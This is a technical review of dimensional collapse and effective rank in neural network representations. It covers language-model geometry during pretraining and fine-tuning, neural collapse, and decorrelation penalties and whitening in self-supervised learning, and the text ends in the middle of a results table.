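Dinh and Vo trained an image model on 100,000 ImageNet photos and a text model on 100,000 English sentences, using the same schedule. They measured the entropy effective rank of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues on held-out data. The text model's effective rank stayed near 4.7 until step 9,340, briefly jumped, and then fell to 1.57. The context was a poor predictor of the text targets well before that, which supports the claim that ambiguity preceded collapse.

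The comparison between the image and text models is weaker than it looks. The healthy image model had an effective rank of only 4.7 to 4.85 in a 1,280-dimensional layer, barely higher than the text model's before it failed, so the two differed far more in stability than in the number of directions they used. The text model also became unstable while its learning rate was still rising towards 0.001, and a gentler schedule designed for text might have delayed or prevented the failure.

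A separate test compared several training methods on the same network, using three million sentences. The JEPA model scored at chance level on both tasks, with 50.0% at deciding whether film reviews were positive and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, which predicts a probability for each possible missing word, scored 81.9% and 59.7%. BYOL did no better than chance on the reviews when its two views were masked copies of a sentence, but reached 61.8% when one view was the full sentence and the other had some words replaced. Dinh and Vo's explanation predicts this improvement, since replacing words leaves no gaps to fill. Barlow Twins reached 64.3% with the same masking as BYOL, so ambiguous text need not cause collapse when the loss also penalises correlated outputs.

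## Do large language models show dimensional collapse?

Large language models concentrate most of their variance in far fewer directions than their layers have dimensions, but they collapse less than image classifiers can. The apparent severity depends on the measurement, because researchers use "collapse" for at least three different properties of a layer. The evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest current models.

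### Similar tokens, correlated dimensions and few directions

In a language model, the rows of the representation matrix Z are tokens. Cosine similarity compares these rows, correlation compares the columns, and effective rank counts the directions in which the rows vary.

Adding the same vector to every token shows how far these measurements can diverge. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a shared vector m and a deviation of typical length s that differs from token to token. In a wide layer, unrelated deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between two tokens is approximately

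$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

If m is three times as long as the typical deviation, the cosine is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as m grows. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each column, which removes m, so the correlations don't change. Effective rank changes only if the researcher skips that subtraction.

The table shows two separate changes to a layer that starts with 1,000 independent dimensions of equal variance. Effective rank here is an entropy-based count of the eigenvalues.

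| Layer | Average cosine between tokens | Average absolute correlation a | Effective rank, centred | Effective rank, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original plus a shared vector, three times the typical length | 0.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Ten independent signals, each copied into 100 dimensions | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

Tokens can therefore be nearly parallel in a layer with no redundancy, or have an average cosine of zero in a layer whose dimensions are badly redundant.

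### Rogue dimensions

In many transformers, a few coordinates, which researchers call outlier or rogue dimensions, take values far larger than all the others. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that a few of these dimensions can dominate both cosine and Euclidean similarity, as Eliasof (2026) notes in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*.

Suppose 767 of a layer's 768 dimensions have mean 0 and variance 1, while the last always has a value near 80. The cosine between two typical tokens is then about 0.89, even though the tokens are unrelated in the other 767 dimensions. If the last dimension also varies, with a standard deviation of 50, it accounts for 77% of the variance. The participation ratio of the covariance matrix then drops to 1.7 and its entropy effective rank to 8.2.

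A rogue dimension barely affects the average absolute correlation, because a single dimension is in only 0.26% of the pairs. Such a dimension can make a layer look collapsed by cosine similarity and covariance-based effective rank while the other dimensions remain independent.

### Effective rank during pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the training of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. At each saved checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and kept the last layer's output at the final token of each text. They computed the entropy effective rank from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix of these vectors. They call this RankMe, though the RankMe of Garrido and colleagues uses the singular values of the uncentred Z.

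The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went through three phases:

1. Effective rank fell rapidly at the very start, while the learning rate was still ramping up.
2. It then rose two- to threefold.
3. Finally, variance concentrated again in the leading directions and effective rank fell.

The three-phase pattern appeared at every model size tested, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in intermediate layers as well as the last. There may be more than three phases, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of a further expansion late in training.

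Li and colleagues connect the phases to what the models learn. They compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest matching stretch of preceding text in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement between the two peaked towards the end of the expansion, so the models seem to learn short word sequences in that phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the second and third phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, improved mostly during the compression.

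Across Pythia checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. Later checkpoints are both more accurate and more compressed, which alone would produce a negative correlation. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

They also reproduced the phases in a linear model trained with cross-entropy. The phases appeared only when some tokens were much more frequent than others and the vocabulary was larger than the number of dimensions. Otherwise, effective rank rose and levelled off. Frequent tokens separate first, and the representation expands as predictions for them become more confident. Rare tokens separate later, when there are no spare dimensions left. Each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the new information goes mostly into directions that are already strong, and effective rank falls.

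Studies report trends in effective rank more often than absolute values. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, applied the same entropy-based measure to centred covariance matrices from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 dimensions per layer. They left out the first token of each sequence because of its extreme activations. Averaged over the 28 layers, the effective rank was about 165 on Wikipedia text, or 16% of the width, and about 50 on numerical time series. Effective rank therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, and a model tested on unfamiliar data may look more collapsed than it is.

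### Removing the strongest directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models need. They removed the leading principal components from the representations, or kept only those components, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where random guessing among the four options scores 25%.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 | Only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
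| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The ten directions with the most variance were nearly irrelevant to the task, and the information that mattered was in the many weaker ones. Li and colleagues therefore prefer measures that use the whole spectrum, such as effective rank. But effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance, so a few strong directions that the model doesn't need may greatly lower it. A low effective rank in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses few directions.

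### What later training stages do

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked one such sequence, Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised effective rank, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then raised it further. The third stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, lowered it.

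They relate the increase under DPO to contrastive learning, because DPO's loss has the form of a contrastive loss with a single negative example. The decrease under reinforcement learning coincided with less varied answers. On mathematics competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to solve it within 256. The narrower representation might cause the loss of variety, or rewarding a few successful approaches might cause both.

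Training on a narrow task can compress a model much more. When Roger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25 and its text predictions got much worse. On time series, its average effective rank fell less, from about 50 to 27, and it rose in the middle layers while falling in the early and late ones.

### Why language models escape neural collapse

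Next-token prediction is classification with one class per token in the vocabulary. Under neural collapse, every position followed by the same token would get the same last-layer vector. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, tested how close 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families come to this.

Abrahao grouped positions by their next token, then sorted the tokens into ten broader categories by clustering their average vectors. Total variance is the sum of the variance between positions with the same next token, between tokens in the same category, and between categories. Neural collapse would reduce the first of these to zero.

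| Model | Same next token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The first part made up 79% to 91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose average token vectors were nearly parallel. This share did not change consistently with model size, so larger models don't seem to be closer to collapse.

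The probabilities of the next word depend on all the text before it, whereas image labels rarely depend on anything outside the image. Two contexts may both be followed by "the" but differ greatly in how likely "a" was, so giving them the same vector would make the predictions worse. Abrahao proves a version of this for categories of two tokens. If the choice between the tokens depends on context, the vectors must differ by at least an amount proportional to the information the context provides.

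The data support only part of the theory. Across four models and four ways of forming categories, tokens within a category varied more where context carried more information about the choice. Total variance was not related to this information. The measured link therefore concerns the second column of numbers, which is a small share of the variance. The claim that the much larger first column consists of stored context is still an inference.

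Abrahao also found a flaw in a common test for neural collapse. The test checks whether the average cosine between K centred class means is close to −1/(K − 1). Centred means add up to zero, so if their lengths are equal, the average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1) however they are arranged. Only the spread of the individual cosines can show whether the means are equally far apart. Abrahao withdrew some of his own earlier results for this reason.

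A model without neural collapse can still have dimensional collapse. The variation between positions with the same next token could span hundreds of directions or only a few, and the three shares can't show which.

### From layer to layer

Eliasof measured how effective rank changes with depth in 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families, using multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks. For each prompt and layer, he subtracted the average token vector and computed the covariance between token positions. If H is the centred matrix with one row per token, this covariance is proportional to HHᵀ, whereas the covariance between dimensions is proportional to HᵀH. The two have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so his entropy effective rank also measures how many directions the token vectors use. However, each value covers a single prompt and can't exceed the number of tokens minus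 one.

In all 14 models, effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose again. The profile was flat before training, so the models learn this dip. It persisted when the prompts were reworded and also appeared during open-ended text generation. Intermediate predictions became more accurate mostly after the minimum, which Eliasof interprets as the models compressing the question and then comparing the answers.

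In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. Attention can raise effective rank by adding information about the surrounding text to each token's vector, so two occurrences of the same word end up with different vectors.

In toy models, attention can raise effective rank without keeping it high. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) compares small transformers with attention-free networks on artificial symbol sequences, measuring effective rank as a soft count of directions. When the sequences had long-range structure, the transformer's first layer raised the count from 12.9 to 25.4, and it stayed between 25 and 27 in later layers. The attention-free network's count fell to about 1.8. When the sequences had only short-range structure, the transformer's count rose from 15.5 to 20.2 in the first layer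 but ended at 2.7.

Attention can also reduce the rank of representations. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that a network made only of attention layers loses rank doubly exponentially with depth, because repeated averaging makes tokens alike. They also showed that skip connections and MLPs counteract this. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) describes a practical case in models with about 370 million parameters and seven attention layers in a row. At the higher of two learning rates, the entropy effective rank of the early layers fell below 10 in a 1,024-dimensional space, and training later diverged. Models with Mamba-2 layers, which mix tokens differently, kept higher ranks.

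The stable rank in those attention layers, also measured on the token vectors, was close to 1. The formula as printed doesn't subtract the mean, so a large component shared by all the vectors could produce that result. But the vectors had also become orders of magnitude longer than in the Mamba-2 models, which suggests a more serious problem than a harmless offset. Whether attention raises or lowers effective rank thus depends on the layers around it and on training. Activation functions, normalisation and the choice of optimizer also matter.

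### Embedding condensation

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, use "embedding condensation" to mean that the vectors of all tokens in a text point in nearly the same direction. For each layer, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in a text, using 100 Wikipedia texts, and then computed the rank correlation between this average and the layer's position. A value near 1 means that tokens become steadily more alike with depth, and a negative value that they become less alike.

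Within each model family, smaller models condensed more. In GPT-2, nearly all the cosines in the deep layers were close to 1, while the trend was weaker in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. The rank correlation does not depend on how large the cosines are, so part of the difference could come from cosines rising more steadily rather than being higher. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern, though less clearly, in the average cosine of the last few layers. They also trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in MLP width, and again the wider ones condensed less.

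Condensation was strongest before training. In Olmo-3 7B, the rank correlation was strongly positive at initialisation, then fell and eventually turned negative. Training small models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large model, did not reliably reduce condensation.

Roger and colleagues found that effective rank on time series averaged about 440 in Qwen3-0.6B with random weights and about 50 after pretraining. The study that measured cosine similarity used different models and inputs, but together the results suggest that an untrained transformer can look more collapsed than a trained one by cosine similarity and less collapsed by effective rank. A large shared vector in the untrained network would explain both results.

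To spread tokens out, Liu and colleagues added a dispersion loss to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i\neq j} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\arccos(\cos(z_i, z_j))}{\pi\tau}\right),$$

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of two tokens in the same text and τ is a constant. The angle between two tokens appears with a minus sign in the exponent, so pairs at small angles contribute most and minimising the loss pushes them apart. They applied it at every layer with a weight of 0.1 and τ = 1.

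In the first experiment, they continued training existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They also tried a decorrelation penalty, which targets dimensions instead of tokens. The table gives average scores over ten language benchmarks, with three runs per trained model.

| Model | Before | Further training | With decorrelation penalty | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
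| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.41 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 38.81 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 46.62 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.01 | 55.68 |

Further training with the dispersion loss improved scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points over ordinary further training and took 3% to 5% more computing time. The decorrelation penalty improved scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points over the same baseline. On the smallest model, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

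In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens. The dispersion loss raised the average score by 1.17 points, from 34.84 to 36.01. Scores rose on six benchmarks and fell on four. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points and accounts for more than half of the average gain. The average gain on the other nine benchmarks was about 0.5 points. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, both models scored about 25%, which is chance. The result is encouraging for small models, but it needs repeated runs.

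It's also unclear from the benchmark gains whether the extra directions helped. Training can lower the dispersion loss just by shrinking a vector that all tokens share, which leaves every correlation between dimensions unchanged.

Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) use a related penalty in *ShiftRAG*, a system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. They describe the growing similarity of tokens in deep layers as rank collapse and penalise L, the squared cosines between different tokens, summed over all ordered pairs and divided by the square of the number of tokens T. The participation ratio of the vectors, after scaling each to length 1 but without centring, is then

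$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{T}{1 + T L}.$$

Their penalty therefore controls a count of directions, but a shared vector alone can lower that count. If every cosine is 0.9, the count is about 1.2 for any long text.

### Sensitivity to the input

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports that small changes to the input persist through Llama 3.1 8B in only about seven of 4,096 directions. This number measures the output's sensitivity to those changes, so it can't be compared with the effective ranks above.

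They started with the Jacobian of each layer, the matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for each tiny change in its input. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small change at the first layer on the last. They computed the entropy effective rank from the squared singular values of this product, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma 4 E4B it was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, it was about 326 with random weights and 42 after training, so most of the narrowing in that model comes from training.

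A covariance matrix describes how activations vary across many inputs, whereas a Jacobian describes how they change near one input. If a layer returns its input unchanged and all the inputs lie on one line, the Jacobian is the identity matrix and has full rank, but the activations vary in only one direction. Conversely, on the closed curve of sines and cosines described earlier, the features vary in all 512 directions overall, but a small change in the angle moves them in only one.

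Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in concluding that the bottleneck limits how many independent features one pass through the network can carry. Effective rank is a soft count, so a value of 6.7 means that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest, which may still carry usable signals. The Jacobian also describes only the response to tiny changes in the input. Replacing one word with another is a large change, and the response to it can differ from what the Jacobian predicts.

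### Measurements of correlation between dimensions

Direct measurements of correlation between the dimensions of a language model are scarce, and those that come closest don't give the average absolute correlation.

Fernando and Guitchounts computed the correlations between all 4,096 dimensions, using the last token of each of the 1,000 passages. They kept the 20 strongest for each dimension and searched the resulting network for clusters, finding between 6 and 87 per layer. They do not report the average correlation. With 1,000 samples, the 20 strongest of 4,095 purely random correlations would all exceed about 0.09, so having 20 correlations above that level is not in itself evidence of redundancy.

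In *Towards Large Model Feature Coding*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to compress activations for transmission between computers. They treated the table of activations like an image and computed the Pearson correlation between neighbouring entries. In an early layer of Qwen3, the correlation was 0.002 between neighbouring dimensions and 0.118 between neighbouring tokens. The difference was much larger in the vision model DINOv3, where the correlation between neighbouring tokens reached 0.86 in the deepest layer and the correlation between neighbouring dimensions stayed at zero. Pang and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are "largely decorrelated".

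Their data can't establish that. The order of dimensions in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring dimensions are no more likely to be related than any other pair. The correlations are also signed, so positive and negative ones can cancel even in a highly redundant layer. A vector shared by all tokens would inflate the correlation between neighbouring tokens if the calculation pools all the entries, as is usual for images.

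Effective rank roughly indicates how large the correlations need to be. If all 1,024 dimensions of Qwen3-0.6B had equal variance, an entropy effective rank of 165 would mean a participation ratio of at most 165. The mean squared correlation q would then be at least 0.005, or a root-mean-square correlation of at least 0.07. Even such weak pairwise correlations would be enough to reduce the effective rank to about a sixth of the number of dimensions. In practice, rogue dimensions make the variances unequal, so the true correlations could be smaller.

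## Do decorrelation penalties and whitening work?

Some self-supervised methods lose 15 points of accuracy or more without decorrelation penalties. In supervised training, the penalties add several points in small networks but almost nothing in larger ones. Lower correlation between dimensions, higher effective rank and better accuracy are separate results, but papers often show one and assume the others.

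### One step of a covariance penalty

In supervised training, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, added a penalty called DeCov to the classification loss. If C is the covariance matrix of a hidden layer over a batch of n inputs, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

The sum skips the diagonal because there is no reason to want small variances. The gradient for dimension i on input m is

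$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DeCov}}}{\partial h_i^m} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}\,(h_j^m - \mu_j),$$

where μ_j is the batch mean of dimension j. (Cogswell and colleagues print this without the factor of 2, which only rescales the penalty's weight.) A dimension j therefore pushes on dimension i only if the two covary and j is away from its mean on that input.

Suppose two dimensions, x₁ and x₂, have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the step size is such that x₁ becomes x₁ − 0.1x₂ and x₂ becomes x₂ − 0.1x₁. An input at (1, 1) moves to (0.9, 0.9), and an input at (1, −1) moves to (1.1, −1.1). The step shrinks the cloud of points along its long diagonal and stretches it along the short one.

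The squeezing also makes the activations smaller, which lowers the covariance without making the dimensions less correlated. Setting all the layer's weights to zero would minimise DeCov, and only the classification loss prevents this. A penalty on the squared correlation avoids the problem. A gradient step on this penalty changes x₁ to x₁ − 0.1(x₂ − 0.8x₁) and x₂ to x₂ − 0.1(x₁ − 0.8x₂).

| | Before | After a covariance step | After a correlation step |
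|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each dimension | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Covariance | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Neither the covariance penalty nor the correlation penalty separates dimensions that are exact copies. If x₁ equals x₂, the covariance penalty shrinks both by the same amount, and the correlation penalty has a gradient of zero. Random initial weights make exact copies rare, but nearly identical dimensions separate slowly.

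### Barlow Twins, VICReg and LeJEPA

Zbontar and colleagues introduced a correlation penalty for self-supervised training in *Barlow Twins* (2021). The method standardises each projector output over the batch and computes C_ij, the correlation between output i for one view of each image and output j for the other view. The loss is

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i\sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

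The first term makes each output match between views, and the off-diagonal term pushes the correlations between different outputs across views towards zero. The off-diagonal term therefore misses some redundancy within a view. For example, two outputs that both respond to the random brightness of each view correlate within a view but not across views. The first term discourages such outputs because they match poorly between views.

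*VICReg* (2021), by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, uses covariances but adds a term to stop the outputs from shrinking. Besides the squared distance between views, its loss contains

$$v = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\!\big(0,\, 1 - \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2,$$

computed separately for each view. The variance term v has a gradient only for outputs whose standard deviation is below 1. In the two-dimension example, the covariance step lowers the standard deviation to 0.92, and v pushes it back up. When every output has variance 1, the covariance term c equals (d − 1)q, so VICReg penalises the mean squared correlation q, not the average absolute correlation a.

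*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces both terms with a target for the whole distribution of embeddings, an isotropic Gaussian, which is a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is the safest choice when the later task is unknown. One of their arguments is that when a classifier or regression is fitted to the embeddings by least squares, the total variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ_k over the eigenvalues λ_k of the embeddings' covariance matrix. For eigenvalues 1 and 1 the sum is 2, but for 1.8 and 0.2 it is 5.6.

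More variable weights, however, need not mean worse predictions. Without a penalty on the weights, least squares makes the same predictions from any two sets of features related by an invertible linear map. The companion argument, for a classifier with a weight penalty, does concern predictions, but it proves only that unequal eigenvalues are worse for at least one task.

The penalty itself, called SIGReg, projects a batch onto random directions and tests whether each set of projections looks normal. For a unit direction u and n embeddings z_k, it compares the average of $e^{it\,u^Tz_k}$ with its value for a standard normal distribution:

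$$T(u) = n\int \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e^{it\,u^T z_k} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

where w is a weighting function. SIGReg averages T over the directions. In the two-dimension example, projections onto the long diagonal have variance 1.8 and those onto the short diagonal 0.2, so the penalty squeezes one and stretches the other. Unlike a covariance penalty, it also detects uncorrelated but dependent dimensions, such as the X-shaped cloud described earlier. Its cost grows in proportion to the batch size and the number of dimensions, whereas a covariance matrix has d² entries.

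Balestriero and LeCun report 79% linear-evaluation accuracy on ImageNet with a large vision transformer trained without the slowly updated target encoder that many predictive methods rely on.

### Why small batches add noise

All these penalties use the statistics of one batch. For independent outputs, chance adds about 1/(n − 1) to each squared correlation, where n is the batch size. With 2,048 outputs of variance 1 and a batch of 256 images, VICReg's covariance term is about 8 even if the outputs are independent. Without sampling error, true correlations of about 0.06 between all pairs would give the same value.

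The penalty's gradient pushes apart pairs of outputs that correlate by chance in a batch. The next batch has different chance correlations, so with a correlation penalty these pushes mostly cancel and only make training noisier. With a covariance penalty, they also tend to shrink the outputs' variances, because the expected squared covariance of two independent, normally distributed outputs is $s_i^2 s_j^2/(n-1)$, where $s_i^2$ and $s_j^2$ are their variances and $n$ is the batch size. This effect is stronger in smaller batches.

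If a batch has fewer images than the network has outputs, the penalty cannot reach zero. A centred batch of 256 images spans at most 255 directions, so q is at least 0.0034 for 2,048 outputs. Independent outputs give about 0.0039, so almost 90% of their penalty is unavoidable, and removing the rest would only fit the network to that particular batch.

SIGReg has a related weakness, in that it can miss dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 vectors to part of a 64-dimensional space and then adjusted the vectors to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted as normally distributed every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. They chose the vectors to pass the test, but training with SIGReg also minimises the penalty.

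A test on random directions can miss collapsed dimensions because each direction mixes all the dimensions. If 16 of the 64 are empty, the variance of the projections differs between directions with a standard deviation of 0.10, close to the 0.09 expected from sampling 256 values from a true normal distribution. Testing more directions didn't help, but batches of 1,024 exposed the collapse to 48 dimensions. The problem gets worse with width. In 256 dimensions, a batch with three quarters of its dimensions collapsed passed the test.

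Comparing every pair of vectors makes this collapse easy to detect. In 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine between independent normal vectors is 1/64, or 0.0156, and it varies by only about 0.0001 between batches of 256. Confining the vectors to 48 dimensions raises the average to at least 0.0170.

### A decorrelated projector on a correlated encoder

Barlow Twins and VICReg apply their penalties after the projector (*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, 2023; *Self-Supervised Learning for Neural Topic Models with Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, 2025), so the penalties don't act directly on the encoder.

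Suppose the encoder outputs x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A linear projector can compute (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6 and (x₁ − x₂)/√0.4, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance penalty on the projector's output is then zero, so it doesn't push the encoder to change, even though x₁ and x₂ still have correlation 0.8.

A linear projector can't create new directions, so 100 uncorrelated outputs require an encoder that varies in at least 100 directions. A nonlinear projector can produce more uncorrelated outputs than that. From a single normally distributed encoder dimension x, it can compute x and a rescaled x² − 1, the uncorrelated pair from the earlier example. The penalty therefore may not reduce correlation in the encoder, so the correlation has to be measured there.

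### DeCov in supervised networks

Cogswell and colleagues tested decorrelation on a task where it ought to help. They placed two handwritten digits side by side and trained a network to name both. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but the test images had no such link. Features for the left and right digits should therefore be uncorrelated. The DeCov penalty raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.75% to 97.99%.

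The table shows test accuracy for that experiment and for three ordinary image tasks.

| Task | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right digit of a pair | 96.75% | 97.39% | 97.99% | 97.81% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100, same design | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

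On CIFAR-10, DeCov mainly reduced overfitting: training accuracy fell from 100% to 88.78%, while test accuracy rose by 4.5 points. An ordinary weight penalty reached only 75.29% test accuracy, so the benefit didn't come just from smaller weights. On ImageNet, the gain was 0.2 points. With AlexNet, an older and larger network, dropout alone usually did slightly better than dropout combined with DeCov, and up to a couple of points better than DeCov alone.

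DeCov's weight needed retuning for each dataset. Adding the penalty when fine-tuning networks already trained with dropout left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Dropout alone also lowered the covariances, which may explain why the two methods overlap. In these experiments, DeCov lowered covariance and, in small networks, improved accuracy. Cogswell and colleagues did not measure effective rank, and because DeCov can lower covariance by shrinking activations, the drop in covariance doesn't show how much the correlations fell.

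### Removing the redundancy term, and removing too much redundancy

The clearest evidence that decorrelation matters in self-supervised training comes from Zollikofer and colleagues. Their method, SSLPM, keeps the matching term of Barlow Twins but replaces the off-diagonal term with a predictor, which is trained to reconstruct a random half of the projector's outputs from the other half. The encoder is trained to increase the predictor's error. One version solves a linear regression exactly at each step. Others train the predictor by gradient descent, with either one layer, which can find only linear relations, or three, which can find nonlinear ones.

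They trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 400 epochs on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Redundancy term | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 92.21% | 70.94% | 80.31% |
| SSLPM, exact linear regression | 92.70% | 70.46% | 79.17% |
| SSLPM, one-layer predictor | 90.39% | 67.74% | 76.19% |
| SSLPM, three-layer predictor | 86.69% | 47.65% | 64.27% |
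| None | 77.71% | 34.05% | 50.81% |

Without a redundancy term, accuracy fell by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 points on CIFAR-100. Without that term, nothing prevented the outputs from all carrying the same signal, as they did in Hua and colleagues' rescaled network.

Too strong a redundancy penalty can lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.01 had about the same effect as no penalty, and accuracy dropped sharply above 0.25, even though the projector's outputs kept getting harder to predict. During training, the matching loss dropped nearly to zero, then rose again as redundancy fell. Extra independent outputs have to carry signals that match less well between views, so past some point, reducing redundancy raises the matching loss.

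Raising the weight also didn't reliably lower redundancy in the encoder. Among Barlow Twins and SSLPM models trained with different settings on CIFAR-10, those with lower linear redundancy (LR, the share of each dimension that a weighted sum of the others recovers) in the encoder's output tended to be more accurate. Average absolute correlation a and nonlinear redundancy each had a best level, and accuracy was lower in models below that level.

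With a predictor of two or more layers, the method lost accuracy and also removed less redundancy. The experiment therefore doesn't support penalising nonlinear redundancy, but it doesn't show whether removing it would help or harm. The one-layer version left the least redundancy of the SSLPM models by every measure, but was 2.3 points less accurate than exact regression on CIFAR-10.

The small-batch problem also affects the regression. With too few rows, a regression fits any target exactly, so its error no longer measures redundancy. Training collapsed at a batch size of 64 with little or no penalty on the regression weights. A well-chosen penalty largely solved the problem, giving 91.67% accuracy at a batch size of 32 and 92.96% at 128.

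The fall in linear and nonlinear redundancy with deeper projectors, described earlier, appeared on all three datasets.

Zollikofer and colleagues found a weak link between redundancy and accuracy when they compared different self-supervised methods. Linear redundancy showed no sign of a linear relationship with accuracy on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.79) or CIFAR-100 (p = 0.93). On ImageNet-100, encoders that were less redundant by any of the three measures tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was significant for the linear and nonlinear measures. Each comparison has only about ten models, too few to explain why the datasets differ.

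Zollikofer and colleagues note that every method that beat SSLPM (BYOL, Barlow Twins, VICReg and NNCLR) had less redundant encoders, and they conclude that good methods reduce redundancy implicitly. But Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce it explicitly, so only BYOL and NNCLR support this conclusion, and NNCLR beat SSLPM by just 0.05 points on one dataset.

There is also evidence that methods without a decorrelation penalty, such as SimSiam, can decorrelate dimensions. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split SimSiam's gradient into a part shared by the whole batch and a remainder. They found that the shared part counteracts complete collapse and the remainder decorrelates the dimensions.

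### Whitening the encoder's output

Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth avoided the gap between projector and encoder by making whitening the encoder's last layer, both in training and in testing. They subtracted the mean μ and multiplied by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix:

$$\hat z = C^{-1/2}(z - \mu).$$

They tested six self-supervised methods with two encoders (ResNet-18 and ConvNeXtV2-Pico) on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Their headline is a gain of 1 to 5 points. In the detailed results, linear-evaluation accuracy rose in 30 of 36 comparisons, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Nearest-neighbour accuracy often rose more, by up to 5.3 points for BYOL. Grouping the linear-evaluation results by method shows a pattern:

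| Method | Already penalises correlation? | Change in accuracy (points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | No | +1.1 to +2.8 | +1.7 |
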